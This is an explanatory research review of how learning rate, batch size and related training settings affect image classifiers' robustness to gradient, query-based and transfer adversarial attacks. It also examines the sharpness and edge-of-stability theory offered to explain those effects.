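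Undertraining confounds the comparison, however. If the learning rate halves every five epochs, the rates summed over 100 epochs come to no more than ten epochs at the initial rate. Kamath and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, so with a batch size of 2,048 the whole run would amount to only about 200 updates at the initial rate. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell along with FGSM accuracy as batches grew, which it had not done in Yao and colleagues' table. The higher rate therefore probably helped partly by letting the network finish learning.

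The same doubt applies to the momentum results. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, more momentum raised both clean and FGSM accuracy. When the learning rate grew with the batch size, momentum made no significant difference.

One exception was a small network with dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training), trained on Fashion-MNIST at a constant learning rate of 0.01. Its accuracy under both FGSM and PGD was higher when it was trained with larger batches, and its sharpness also rose. Large batches, and by extension small learning rates, therefore do not always make a network easier to fool, even when they lead to a sharper minimum.

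### Why didn't the input gradients predict FGSM accuracy?

The first-order estimate implies that a network with smaller input gradients should be harder to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fitted that pattern, but Yao and colleagues' networks did not. C1 had a smaller input gradient norm on test images when trained with a batch size of 512 than with 32 (10.4 against 23.6), but its FGSM accuracy was also lower (12.9% against 31.2%). For C2, increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 reduced the norm from 42 to 17 and FGSM accuracy from 38% to 22%. Yao and colleagues suggested that large batches produce less stable decision boundaries, but this mostly restates the result.

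The choice of norm could account for some of the mismatch. FGSM depends on the sum of the absolute gradients, whereas the usual norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a given norm, the sum is larger when the gradient is spread more evenly over the pixels. To reverse the ranking of the two C1 networks, the ratio of the sum to the norm would have to be more than twice as large at 512 as in the other network. Yao and colleagues don't report this ratio.

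A more likely reason is that the loss is almost flat around a confidently classified image. At a batch size of 16, the norm of C1's input gradient on the training images was only 0.05. An FGSM step with ε = 0.02 has a Euclidean length of 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1, so to first order the loss can rise by at most 0.055 on average. But an image cannot be misclassified until the probability of its correct class drops to a half or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. By this estimate, FGSM could change the prediction on at most 8% of the training images, but it changed the prediction on 52%.

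The loss stays low until the attack has used up most of the margin, and then it climbs. Its gradient at the original image therefore depends heavily on the network's confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and compare two networks on the same image:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of absolute gradients of the score gap | 200 | 400 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0067 | 0.0009 |
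| Sum of absolute gradients of the loss | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| Reduction in margin from FGSM at ε = 0.02 | 4 | 8 |

FGSM changes network B's prediction but not network A's, even though B's loss gradient is only about a quarter as large. Yao and colleagues did not report the margins or the gradients of the score gap, but they said that the best attack would push an image towards the decision boundary instead of just raising the loss.

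The test-set gradients are also misleading because their average may come almost entirely from images the classifier gets wrong before any attack. They are hundreds of times larger than the training-set gradients, probably because about a quarter of the test images are misclassified and the loss is steep at those images. Those images count as failures whatever FGSM does to them.

The test-set gradient norms may still be informative. On a confidently misclassified image, the loss gradient is about as large as the gradient of the score gap. Dividing the test-set norms by the share of misclassified images gives about 101 at a batch size of 32 and 50 at 512, so the small-batch network's scores were perhaps twice as steep. One explanation is that all its scores were larger, which would not in itself make the network harder to fool. The stopping rule allows such a difference, since it required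 a training loss of 0.001 "or better".

### Could FGSM have failed on the small-batch networks?

Larger scores would also make FGSM less reliable, through rounding and by giving extra weight to the closest rival class, so part of the advantage of small batches might come from the attack failing. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 gives some reason to suspect this. At a batch size of 64, its accuracy dropped from 71% to 40% as ε went from 0 to 0.01, but only to 34% at 0.02. In the FAB paper, the smallest change that fooled the CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.006. For many of the images that the ResNet-18 still classified correctly at 0.02, FGSM's single step probably missed a nearby image that the network would have misclassified.

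Yao and colleagues saw no difference when they replaced FGSM with a ten-step version, but the ten-step attack does not look dependable. In another of the paper's experiments, it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.5%, compared with 15.3% under FGSM. But on an MNIST network it was weaker than FGSM, leaving 77% accuracy instead of 60%, which should not happen with a well-tuned attack.

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks became weaker as more images were attacked at once, and they linked this to vanishing gradients. Attacking each network in batches of the size used to train it would therefore make large-batch networks look too robust. Yao and colleagues found that large-batch networks were less robust, so this effect cannot have produced their trend.

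The Carlini–Wagner attack offers a partial check, because it works on the gap between class scores and does not weaken when the loss is flat. Using it, Burkard and Lagesse found that larger batches reduced the distance needed to fool their MNIST network by only about 4% to 7%. The direction agrees with Yao and colleagues' result, but the effect looks small beside the fall in FGSM accuracy on MNIST from 53% to 42% as the batch size rose from 64 to 512, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Repeating the C1 experiment with FGSM on the score gap would show how much of the fall from 30.4% to 3.8% reflects a real change in vulnerability.

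## Does the answer change when the attacker cannot see the network's gradients?

The answer reverses for transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares images on other networks. In experiments Zimmer and Karame published in November 2025, networks trained at small learning rates were harder to fool this way. When the attacker queried the target network instead, networks trained at large rates were more robust, as in most of the FGSM measurements.

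### Two attacks at fifteen learning rates

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs with early stopping, leaving every setting except the learning rate at its default. They averaged results over three training runs at each rate, and each attack altered 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255.

The query attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per image. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that worsen the target's scores. The transfer attack was Common Weakness, which used ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. It searches for altered images that jointly fool the surrogates and lie in a flat region of high loss, because such images are more likely to fool other networks too.

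| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.0004 | 85% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.008 | 93% | 1% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 94% | 0% | 26% |
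| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Most of the drop in accuracy under the transfer attack happened between learning rates of 0.0008 and 0.008, well below the usual starting rate. At rates of 0.02 and above, the networks misclassified nearly every attacked image, so lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would give no protection.

The query results are less clear. Robust accuracy barely changed between learning rates of 0.0008 and 0.02, and the peak at 0.08 may be chance. Zimmer and Karame's separate sweeps of weight decay, momentum and batch size also include the default configuration, and its robust accuracy to queries there was 28%, 29% and 34%. Together with the 26% in the table, these results span eight points for nominally identical networks, more than sampling error on 1,000 images should produce. The doubling from 13% to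 26% is probably real, but differences of three or four points are weak evidence.

### ImageNet and ensembles

Zimmer and Karame trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, for 90 epochs at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.4. As the rate increased from 0.001 to 0.1, robust accuracy against query attacks rose from 12% to 34%, while robust accuracy against transfer attacks fell from 20% to 11%. But clean accuracy also rose, from 47% to 69%. Robust accuracy against query attacks was 26% of clean accuracy at a rate of 0.001, 47% at 0.008, and between 46% and 49% at every higher rate. Above 0.008, then, a larger rate hardly helped against query attacks beyond making the network more accurate.

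They also tested ensembles, which average the scores of three, five or seven networks. When every member trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the transfer results looked like those for a single network. With seven members, robust accuracy was 52% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and zero from 0.01 upwards. The query results rose overall but not steadily. With three members, they fell from 33% at 0.0008 to 25% at 0.004, then rose to 39% at 0.2.

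Results were different when the training set was divided among the ensemble's members. At a learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy against transfer attacks was 7% with three members, 45% with five and 63% with seven. The learning rate was the same in all three cases, but the number of members and the amount of data each one had differed. Members with fewer images also make fewer updates per epoch. Zimmer and Karame report their largest gains, 64 points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks, for ensembles of this kind.

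The trends change direction here too. With five members and an even split, robust accuracy against transfer attacks rose from 62% to 69% as the learning rate went from 0.0001 to 0.001, fell to 39% at 0.04 and recovered to 48% at 0.08. In Zimmer and Karame's one test of another architecture, which used five MobileNetV2s with an uneven split of the classes, robust accuracy against query-based attacks peaked at 42% at a rate of 0.02 and was down to 34% at 0.1.

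### How one change can have opposite effects

The first-order calculation for FGSM also covers transfer, except that the attacker has only the signs of the surrogate's gradients. Where these match the target's, the change to the pixel raises the target's loss, and where they don't, it lowers it:

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × (sum of the target's absolute input gradients where the signs agree − the same sum where they disagree)

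Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, derived the equivalent for attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The increase in the target's loss is ε times the length of its input gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To first order, a transfer attack therefore cannot increase the loss more than an attack that uses the target's own gradients.

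Transfer damage depends on the size of the target's gradient and on its similarity to the surrogate's, and the learning rate could push these in opposite directions. Here is an invented example for FGSM at ε = 8/255, applied to the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one:

| | Low-rate network | High-rate network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute gradients of the score gap | 300 | 200 |
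| Share left after disagreements with the surrogate cancel | 5% | 25% |
| Reduction in margin, own gradients | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Reduction in margin, surrogate's gradients | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The low-rate network is the easier one to fool directly and the harder one to fool by transfer.

Zimmer and Karame's measurements of gradient similarity are consistent with this. They compared the input gradients of a surrogate trained at 0.1 with those of targets trained at a range of rates, using all 10,000 test images. The median cosine was around 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and approached zero as the rate fell. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.25 indicates strong similarity.

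They also measured how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change, on 100 images, and found more curvature at lower learning rates. They call a network with little curvature of this kind smooth. (Why a large rate should make a network smoother is a question for the next section.)

Smoothness is the basis of their explanation for the query results. Suppose an attack has to raise the loss by c to change the prediction. If the loss were a straight slope with a gradient of length ‖g‖, the attack would need to move the image by c/‖g‖. When the slope steepens along the way, a shorter move is enough. Zimmer and Karame use a limit proved in 2019, in which σ is the curvature and ‖δ‖ the length of the move:

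‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

With c = 2 and ‖g‖ = 4, the attack must move the image by at least 0.5 if there is no curvature, 0.375 if σ = 1 and 0.25 if σ = 2. These are only guaranteed minimums, so a network with more curvature has a weaker guarantee but isn't necessarily easier to fool. The guarantee is also useless around images that the network classifies with great confidence, because ‖g‖ is tiny there. The second term is then usually larger than the first, which makes the guaranteed minimum negative.

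### The transfer bound

For transfer attacks, Zimmer and Karame adapt a bound from *TRS* (2021), a paper on making the members of an ensemble fail on different images. The bound limits the probability that one altered image fools both the surrogate and the target. It is the sum of two fractions, one for each network. In each fraction, the numerator is the network's average loss on clean images. The denominator is the smallest loss that the network assigns to any wrong label on any image, minus two terms. The first term grows with ε, the network's largest input gradient and the similarity between the two networks' gradients. The second is the curvature times ε².

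The proof assumes that each network's gradient and curvature have finite upper limits, that ε restricts the straight-line distance, and that ε is small enough to keep both denominators positive.

Zimmer and Karame conclude that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, but the formula by itself implies the opposite, because more curvature shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. *TRS* interprets the formula this way and trains the members of its ensembles to be smooth. For Zimmer and Karame's conclusion to hold, the drop in gradient similarity has to outweigh the added curvature. But similarity enters the formula only through the factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2), where S is strictly the highest similarity over all images, not the median. This factor shrinks by about 5% when S falls from 0.25 to 0, and a modest growth in the gradients would cancel that decrease.

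A worse problem for real classifiers is that the bound's denominator is negative for practically any ε if the network confidently mislabels even one image, because the smallest loss for a wrong label is then close to zero. A ResNet-18 with 95% clean accuracy mislabels about 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The case for small learning rates therefore rests on the measured accuracies and similarities rather than on the proof.

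*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) gives some empirical support for looking at smoothness and gradient similarity, because it found that both correlated strongly with the success of transfer attacks. However, it measured the surrogate's smoothness, whereas Zimmer and Karame's argument is about the target's.

### Were the low-rate networks just unlike the surrogates?

All the surrogates were trained with default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, so the mismatch in learning rate might by itself protect a target trained at 0.0001. Zimmer and Karame report no attacks from surrogates trained at low rates, and their similarity measurements also used a surrogate trained at 0.1. An attacker who guessed that the target was trained at a low rate could train surrogates to match.

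Other kinds of mismatch between networks can look like robustness. In a benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), an attack computed on four convolutional networks at once fooled those four at least 99% of the time. The same attack fooled an adversarially trained network 43% of the time, but a vision transformer with standard training only 32% of the time. The transformer's lower rate doesn't show that it was better defended, because its design is very different from that of the four networks used to compute the attack.

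Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine transfer attacks on 181 networks, some ordinary and some with published defences. Attackers did best when the surrogate and the target were both ordinary or both defended. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate lowered accuracy by about five points more than ordinary ones did. If learning rates work the same way, part of the 48% in the first row of the table would disappear once the attacker switched to low-rate surrogates.

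Matching the surrogate to the target doesn't fully explain transfer, though. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transfer better from robust networks to non-robust ones than the reverse. If a high learning rate smooths a network in the way that a defence does, images computed on high-rate surrogates should work well against low-rate targets, but in Zimmer and Karame's experiments they worked badly. The comparison is loose, since a defence changes a network far more than a learning rate does. *Going Further* (2023) found that the surrogate's stage of training also matters, with attacks transferring best from surrogates taken at about the point when the learning rate drops.

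Another possibility is that networks trained at low rates also differ from one another, in which case even a surrogate trained at the same rate would fail. Averaging networks should help more when they have different weaknesses, and averaging seven networks trained on the full dataset raised robust accuracy against query attacks by 20 points at a rate of 0.0002, from 15% to 35%, compared with 14 points at 0.1. Given the spread between sweeps, this six-point difference is only weak evidence.

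The missing experiment is to attack targets trained at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.1 with surrogates trained at each rate. If adversarial examples made with low-rate surrogates easily fooled the low-rate targets, a low learning rate would protect a network only until the attacker worked out which rate the defender had used.

Andreina and colleagues' earlier work does not settle the question either. On CIFAR-10, their ensembles' robust accuracy against transfer attacks was about 35 percentage points higher when each member had its own tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Varying the architecture, optimiser or schedule made no significant difference. But each tuned member trained on a separate part of the data, while every baseline member trained on the full set. Zimmer and Karame later showed that dividing the data can have at least as large an effect without tuning. For seven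 networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1, it raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 0% to 63%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the baseline was already above 90%, Andreina and colleagues' independent tuning added only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

### Clean accuracy and weight decay

Zimmer and Karame's formula for robust accuracy is the fraction of images given to the attacker whose predicted class stays the same after the attack. Taken literally, it would include wrong predictions that didn't change, which would favour undertrained networks.

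The MobileNetV2 ensemble trained at a learning rate of 0.0002 misclassified 43% of clean images, and Square Attack normally leaves such images unchanged. Read literally, the robustness metric would count them as robust, so the ensemble's robust accuracy against query attacks should have been at least 43%, but it was only 16%. The published figures are therefore probably ordinary accuracies over all the sampled images. In that case, undertrained networks start at a disadvantage because they classify fewer clean images correctly, which makes their success against transfer attacks more striking. This disadvantage doesn't fully explain the query results, because the single network's robust accuracy as a share of its clean accuracy still rose from 16% at a rate of 0.0001 to 27% at 0.1.

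A stricter check is to compare networks that have the same clean accuracy for different reasons. Three of the single ResNet-18s had a clean accuracy of 84%, each with one setting changed from the defaults:

| Changed setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
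| Weight decay 0.008 | 84% | 8% | 16% |

Inaccuracy alone clearly doesn't protect a network against transfer attacks. The three networks were practically equal against query attacks, even though two of them were trained with a learning rate 500 times higher than the third's. This suggests that ordinary rates do better against query attacks partly because they produce better-trained networks, not only smoother ones.

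Lowering the learning rate η also slows weight decay, which complicates the transfer result. When Zimmer and Karame kept η at 0.1 and cut the decay coefficient λ from 0.0005 to 0.000004, robust accuracy against transfer attacks rose from 0% to 41% and clean accuracy fell to 87%. The network in the first table with the same product ηλ, trained at η = 0.0008, had a robust accuracy of 39% and the same clean accuracy.

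Other pairs match less well. The network trained with λ = 0.000001 and η = 0.1 had a robust accuracy of only 16% against transfer attacks, compared with 49% for the other network in its pair, trained with η = 0.0002. Still, some of the protection credited to small learning rates may come from weak weight decay.

Larger batches also protected against transfer attacks, but the η/B rule does not correctly predict the size of the effect. Under that rule, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 at a learning rate of 0.1 should be equivalent to lowering the rate to about 0.006. Based on the first table, robust accuracy against transfer attacks would then be between 1% and 5%, but it was measured at 27%. Over the same range of batch sizes, robust accuracy against query attacks fell from 34% to 28%, with most of the drop at the largest batch.

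### What this implies for FGSM

Zimmer and Karame did not run FGSM, but their query results are the closer guide for an attacker who has the target's own gradients. Query attacks and FGSM with those gradients both exploit how the target itself responds to changes in the image. In the query results, as in Wang's sweep and the batch-size experiments, very small rates look worst. Because Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, vanished gradients cannot have produced the advantage of large rates here, though they might have under FGSM.

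Square Attack changes whole patches, while FGSM chooses a direction for each pixel value separately, so a network might resist one better than the other. Square Attack is also fairly weak with only 500 queries, since a stronger attack would have left networks with standard training with almost no accuracy at ε = 8/255.

When the attacker computes FGSM on a surrogate, the transfer results apply, and networks trained at small learning rates should be more robust, at least against surrogates trained at ordinary rates. A single step computed on one surrogate is much weaker than the Common Weakness attack with ten surrogates, so networks trained at 0.1 would probably keep some accuracy. Differences between ordinary learning rates might also become visible, because the weaker attack may not reduce accuracy to zero at all of them, as the stronger one does.

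### Tuning against both attacks

Zimmer and Karame also looked for settings that work against both attacks. For each type of network or ensemble, a genetic algorithm tried 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. The best single network had 87% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 51% to transfer and 30% to queries. Its learning rate was 0.13, slightly above the default, with a weight decay of 0.00002 and a batch size of 1,024. Protection against transfer therefore does not require a small learning rate. (The scores may be a little flattering, since the best of 100 noisy results tends to owe something to luck.)

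Adversarial training was far more robust than the tuned settings. For a single network, its robust accuracy was 18 points higher against transfer attacks, at 69%, and 38 points higher against query attacks, at 68%, while its clean accuracy was one point lower. For the ensembles, its robust accuracy was 7 to 22 points higher against transfer attacks and 21 to 24 points higher against query attacks, while its clean accuracy was one to four points lower.

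Tuning is attractive because the tuned networks take little compute to train. Zimmer and Karame put adversarial training at up to 40 GPU hours per network, whereas their tuned networks needed 41 epochs of standard training on average, compared with 186 for the default settings. The 41 epochs exclude the search for those settings, which requires training networks with 100 different settings.

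## Why might a larger learning rate make a network less sensitive to its pixels?

According to the leading explanation, a large learning rate makes training unstable wherever the loss curves steeply as the weights change, so training should end in a flatter region, where the network's output responds weakly to its weights. Because the first layer multiplies weights by pixels, the output should then also respond weakly to the pixels, which would make FGSM less effective. This could also explain why Zimmer and Karame measured less curvature with respect to the pixels at higher learning rates. Experiments support each step in some set-ups, but the mathematics gives only upper limits, and the connection can fail completely in very simple models.

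### The limit on sharpness

Take a model with a single weight w and a loss of ½hw², a parabola with its minimum at zero. The number h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent moves the weight to

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. Suppose η is 0.1. With a curvature of 5 the multiplier is 0.5, and the weight halves each time. With a curvature of 15 it is −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum but still gets closer. With a curvature of 25 it is −1.5, and each jump lands further out than the last. Training converges only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires

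h < 2/η

The limit is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 at η = 0.01.

A quadratic loss in many weights separates into independent parabolas along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The parabola with the greatest curvature becomes unstable first, so the limit applies to that curvature, the sharpness. Momentum raises the limit to 2(1 + μ)/η, which is 38 at the usual settings of η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. The limit is still inversely proportional to the learning rate.

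### The edge of stability

In full-batch gradient descent, where every update uses the whole training set, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays near that limit while the loss keeps falling. Training can continue there because the loss of a neural network is not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual account of why the sharpness stops rising. Above the limit, the weights swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and these swings push training towards lower sharpness. A loss of ½sx², where x and s are weights, shows how this can happen. The curvature along x is s, so if s exceeds 2/η, x swings more and more widely. But the derivative of the loss with respect to s is ½x², so each update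 also lowers s by ½ηx². Wider swings lower s faster, until it drops below 2/η and the swings die down.

Training does not always reach the edge of stability. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images. They tried learning rates from one ten-millionth to about 1 and recorded the sharpness after 200,000 updates. As the learning rate η increased, the final sharpness fell, then rose, and fell in proportion to 1/η only at high rates.

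The rise in the middle occurred because runs below the edge of stability followed almost the same path into sharper regions, whatever their learning rate. A higher rate took them further along that path in the same number of updates, so it could leave the network sharper. At η = 0.0001, the lowest rate in Zimmer and Karame's experiments, the limit on sharpness with momentum is 38,000, and a network may well finish training without coming near it. If so, the edge of stability can't explain why that network is easier to fool than one trained at 0.001.

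Even at the edge of stability, sharpness only roughly matches 2/η. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. As the rate rose, the sharpness settled at 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48 and 1.62 times 2/η, so it fell more slowly than 1/η. With AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight, the sharpness reached 21 times the theoretical limit. With momentum, gradient descent has a different limit, and the sharpness stayed close to it, at a median of 0.95 times the predicted value.

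### What mini-batches change

Ordinary training uses small batches, and the curvature of the loss differs from one batch to the next. In the one-weight model, let h be the average curvature over the training images and s² its variance from image to image. For a batch of B images, the variance is about s²/B, provided the training set is much larger than the batch. An update then multiplies the squared distance from the minimum, on average, by

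(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B

This must not exceed 1, so a stable minimum has to satisfy

h + s²/(Bh) ≤ 2/η

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) gives the version of this limit for many weights, which goes back to Wu, Ma and E (2018). Noise from small batches tightens the limit, so a minimum has to be flat and also have similar curvature for different images.

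Suppose one image in a hundred has a curvature of 1,000 and the others have zero. The average is 10, half the limit of 20 at η = 0.1, and the variance is 9,900. The left-hand side is 10.2 for batches of 4,096, 17.7 for batches of 128 and 71.9 for batches of 16, so the minimum is stable with the two larger batch sizes but unstable with the smallest.

The condition depends only on η when the noise term is small, and only on the ratio η/B when the noise term dominates, as in Kamath and colleagues' experiments. Noise may also be why the sharpness of Yao and colleagues' C1 networks never exceeded about 80, although the plain limit at their probable starting learning rate is 200.

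Real training can run into either limit. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) restarted training from saved checkpoints on a linearised version of the network. They tried various multiples of the learning rate and batch size to see which would make it diverge. Noise set the limit with small and medium batches, and the ordinary edge of stability set it with large ones. Their network was a language model with 150 million parameters trained with Adam, so the result shows that both regimes occur in practice but not where the boundary between them lies for a ResNet-18.

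### From weights to pixels

To connect sharpness to the pixels, Ma and Ying used the fact that the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix of weights, W₁. Write u = W₁x for the result. Everything later in the network depends on the image only through u. If b is the derivative of an output f with respect to u, the chain rule gives

∇f with respect to W₁ = b xᵀ, which has norm ‖b‖ × ‖x‖

∇f with respect to x = W₁ᵀ b, which has norm at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖b‖

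Here ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Since b appears in both lines, it drops out:

‖input gradient‖ ≤ ‖weight gradient‖ × ‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖

A CIFAR-10 image in which every pixel value is 0.5 has a norm of 27.7. If ‖W₁‖ is 2, the input gradient for that image is at most 0.072 times as long as the weight gradient.

The inequality holds because changing the pixels and changing the first-layer weights both affect the output only through u. For any one image, an FGSM step therefore has the same effect as some change to the first-layer weights. In this example, with ε = 8/255, that change has a norm of at most 0.13. If no change of that size could alter the network's prediction for the image, FGSM couldn't either. However, sharpness describes the average loss over all the training images, whereas FGSM uses the worst direction for each image separately.

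Ma and Ying made the link to flatness for the square loss, the average of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training images. The Hessian of this loss has two parts. One contains the second derivatives of f multiplied by the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and it vanishes when the network fits every training image exactly. The other is built from the weight gradients alone. At a perfect fit, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, T, is therefore

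T = average of ‖weight gradient at xᵢ‖²

Combining this with the first-layer inequality gives

average of ‖input gradient at xᵢ‖² ≤ T × ‖W₁‖² / (smallest ‖xᵢ‖)²

The left-hand side is essentially what Dherin and colleagues called geometric complexity in 2022. It is low when the network's output varies slowly around the data.

The 2/η limit applies only to the largest eigenvalue, while T is the sum of all of them, so T could be far larger. The noise in SGD limits T as well. With one image per batch, an update multiplies the error on that image by about 1 − η‖weight gradient‖², so the squared weight gradients can't average more than 2/η if training is stable. With B images per batch, each image has only 1/B of the influence, so stable training keeps T below 2B/η.

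For batches of 128, T can be at most 2,560 at η = 0.1 and 25,600 at η = 0.01. If ‖W₁‖ is 2 and every image has a norm of 27.7, the root-mean-square input gradient is then at most 3.7 at the higher rate and 11.5 at the lower one.

The first-layer weights are a weak point in this calculation because they change during training. In a fully connected network that Ma and Ying trained on Fashion-MNIST, ‖W₁‖ grew from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 updates and 2.27 after 50,000. The bound contains the square of this norm, so it became almost five times looser for the same T. Ma and Ying found it reassuring that the growth levelled off. But comparing learning rates requires knowing whether ‖W₁‖ ends up larger at some rates than at others, which their average does not show.

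In networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, T and ‖W₁‖ can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged, so FGSM succeeds on the same images. But the derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights become ten times smaller, and those for the next layer's weights ten times larger. Ma and Ying point out that SGD tends to keep neighbouring layers in balance, so training is unlikely to produce such imbalances. Batch normalisation allows a similar rescaling within a single layer, so comparing the sharpness of two ResNets is not very informative unless their weights are similar in size.

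### Do the two gradients move together?

Ma and Ying measured both gradients in networks trained at different learning rates and batch sizes. Their CIFAR-10 network, which they call a VGG-11, was much smaller than the standard VGG-11, with five convolutional layers of 16 to 64 channels. They trained it to distinguish two classes, using 1,000 images of each. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20 and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1, and trained five networks at each setting for 100,000 updates.

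Networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and both tended to be smaller at high learning rates and small batch sizes. The same pattern appeared in the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and in a small ResNet trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100. Because training was long, unfinished learning is unlikely to explain most of the pattern. But Ma and Ying measured the gradients on training images and did not attack the networks. They also showed the results only as scatter plots, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

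The correlation is more persuasive than the theorem for these convolutional networks. The derivation treats every entry of W₁ as a separate weight, but a convolution uses the same few weights at every position in the image, so the derivative with respect to each weight is a sum over positions whose terms can cancel. Suppose an output equals a filter's response to one patch of an image minus its response to another. If the two patches are identical, a small change to the filter alters both responses equally, so the derivative of the output with respect to the filter is zero. Changing the pixels of only one patch still changes the output, so the input gradient is not zero and the inequality fails. Such complete cancellation must be rare in practice, but the inequality is not guaranteed to hold for a ResNet.

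### From the input gradient to FGSM

The first-order estimate for FGSM uses the sum of the absolute input gradients, which is at most √3,072 times their Euclidean norm. At ε = 8/255, therefore,

change in score ≤ (8/255) × √3,072 × ‖input gradient‖ ≈ 1.74 × ‖input gradient‖

The factor reaches 1.74 only if all 3,072 gradient values are the same size. It is about 1.39 if they follow a bell curve, and 0.03 if the whole gradient is concentrated in one pixel value. Changing the learning rate could alter how the gradient is spread over the pixels as well as its norm, but the effect of the spread is probably small for natural-looking gradients.

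The earlier limits of 3.7 and 11.5 on the input gradient become limits of about 6.3 and 20 on the change in score. A two-class network trained with square loss usually aims for a score of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a change of 1 is enough to flip a prediction. Both limits are far above 1, so neither rules out a flip. The theory gives a reason to expect smaller gradients at higher learning rates, but it doesn't guarantee that FGSM will fail on any particular image.

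Square loss helps this argument because a network that fits its targets exactly has the same margin on every training image, whatever the learning rate. If a higher rate makes the input gradients smaller, it also makes them smaller relative to the margins, which resistance to FGSM requires.

### Steadier explanations at higher rates

The most recent experiments come from research on explaining classifiers. An attribution map shows which pixels influenced a prediction, and the simplest kind is the input gradient. A slight change to the image can change the map drastically, even if the prediction stays the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that a large learning rate makes these maps more stable because it lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels.

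Their proposition compares networks trained with SGD at two constant learning rates. On average over the training noise, the largest input curvature at the higher rate should be no greater, approximately, than at the lower rate. It rests on three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence, in a region where the linear stability analysis applies.
- The loss has second derivatives with respect to both the weights and the pixels.
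- A quantity c, which connects the two kinds of curvature, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The quantity c extends Ma and Ying's inequality to every layer, following Dherin and colleagues. Write aₗ for the signals entering layer l and Wₗ for that layer's weights. Then

c = sum over layers of ‖aₗ‖² / (‖Wₗ‖² × ‖derivative of aₗ with respect to the pixels‖²)

For the first layer, aₗ is the image and the term is ‖x‖²/‖W₁‖², as before. Under square loss, the input curvature is at most T/c. Mehrpanah and colleagues take 2/η as the limit on T, which limits the input curvature to 2/(ηc).

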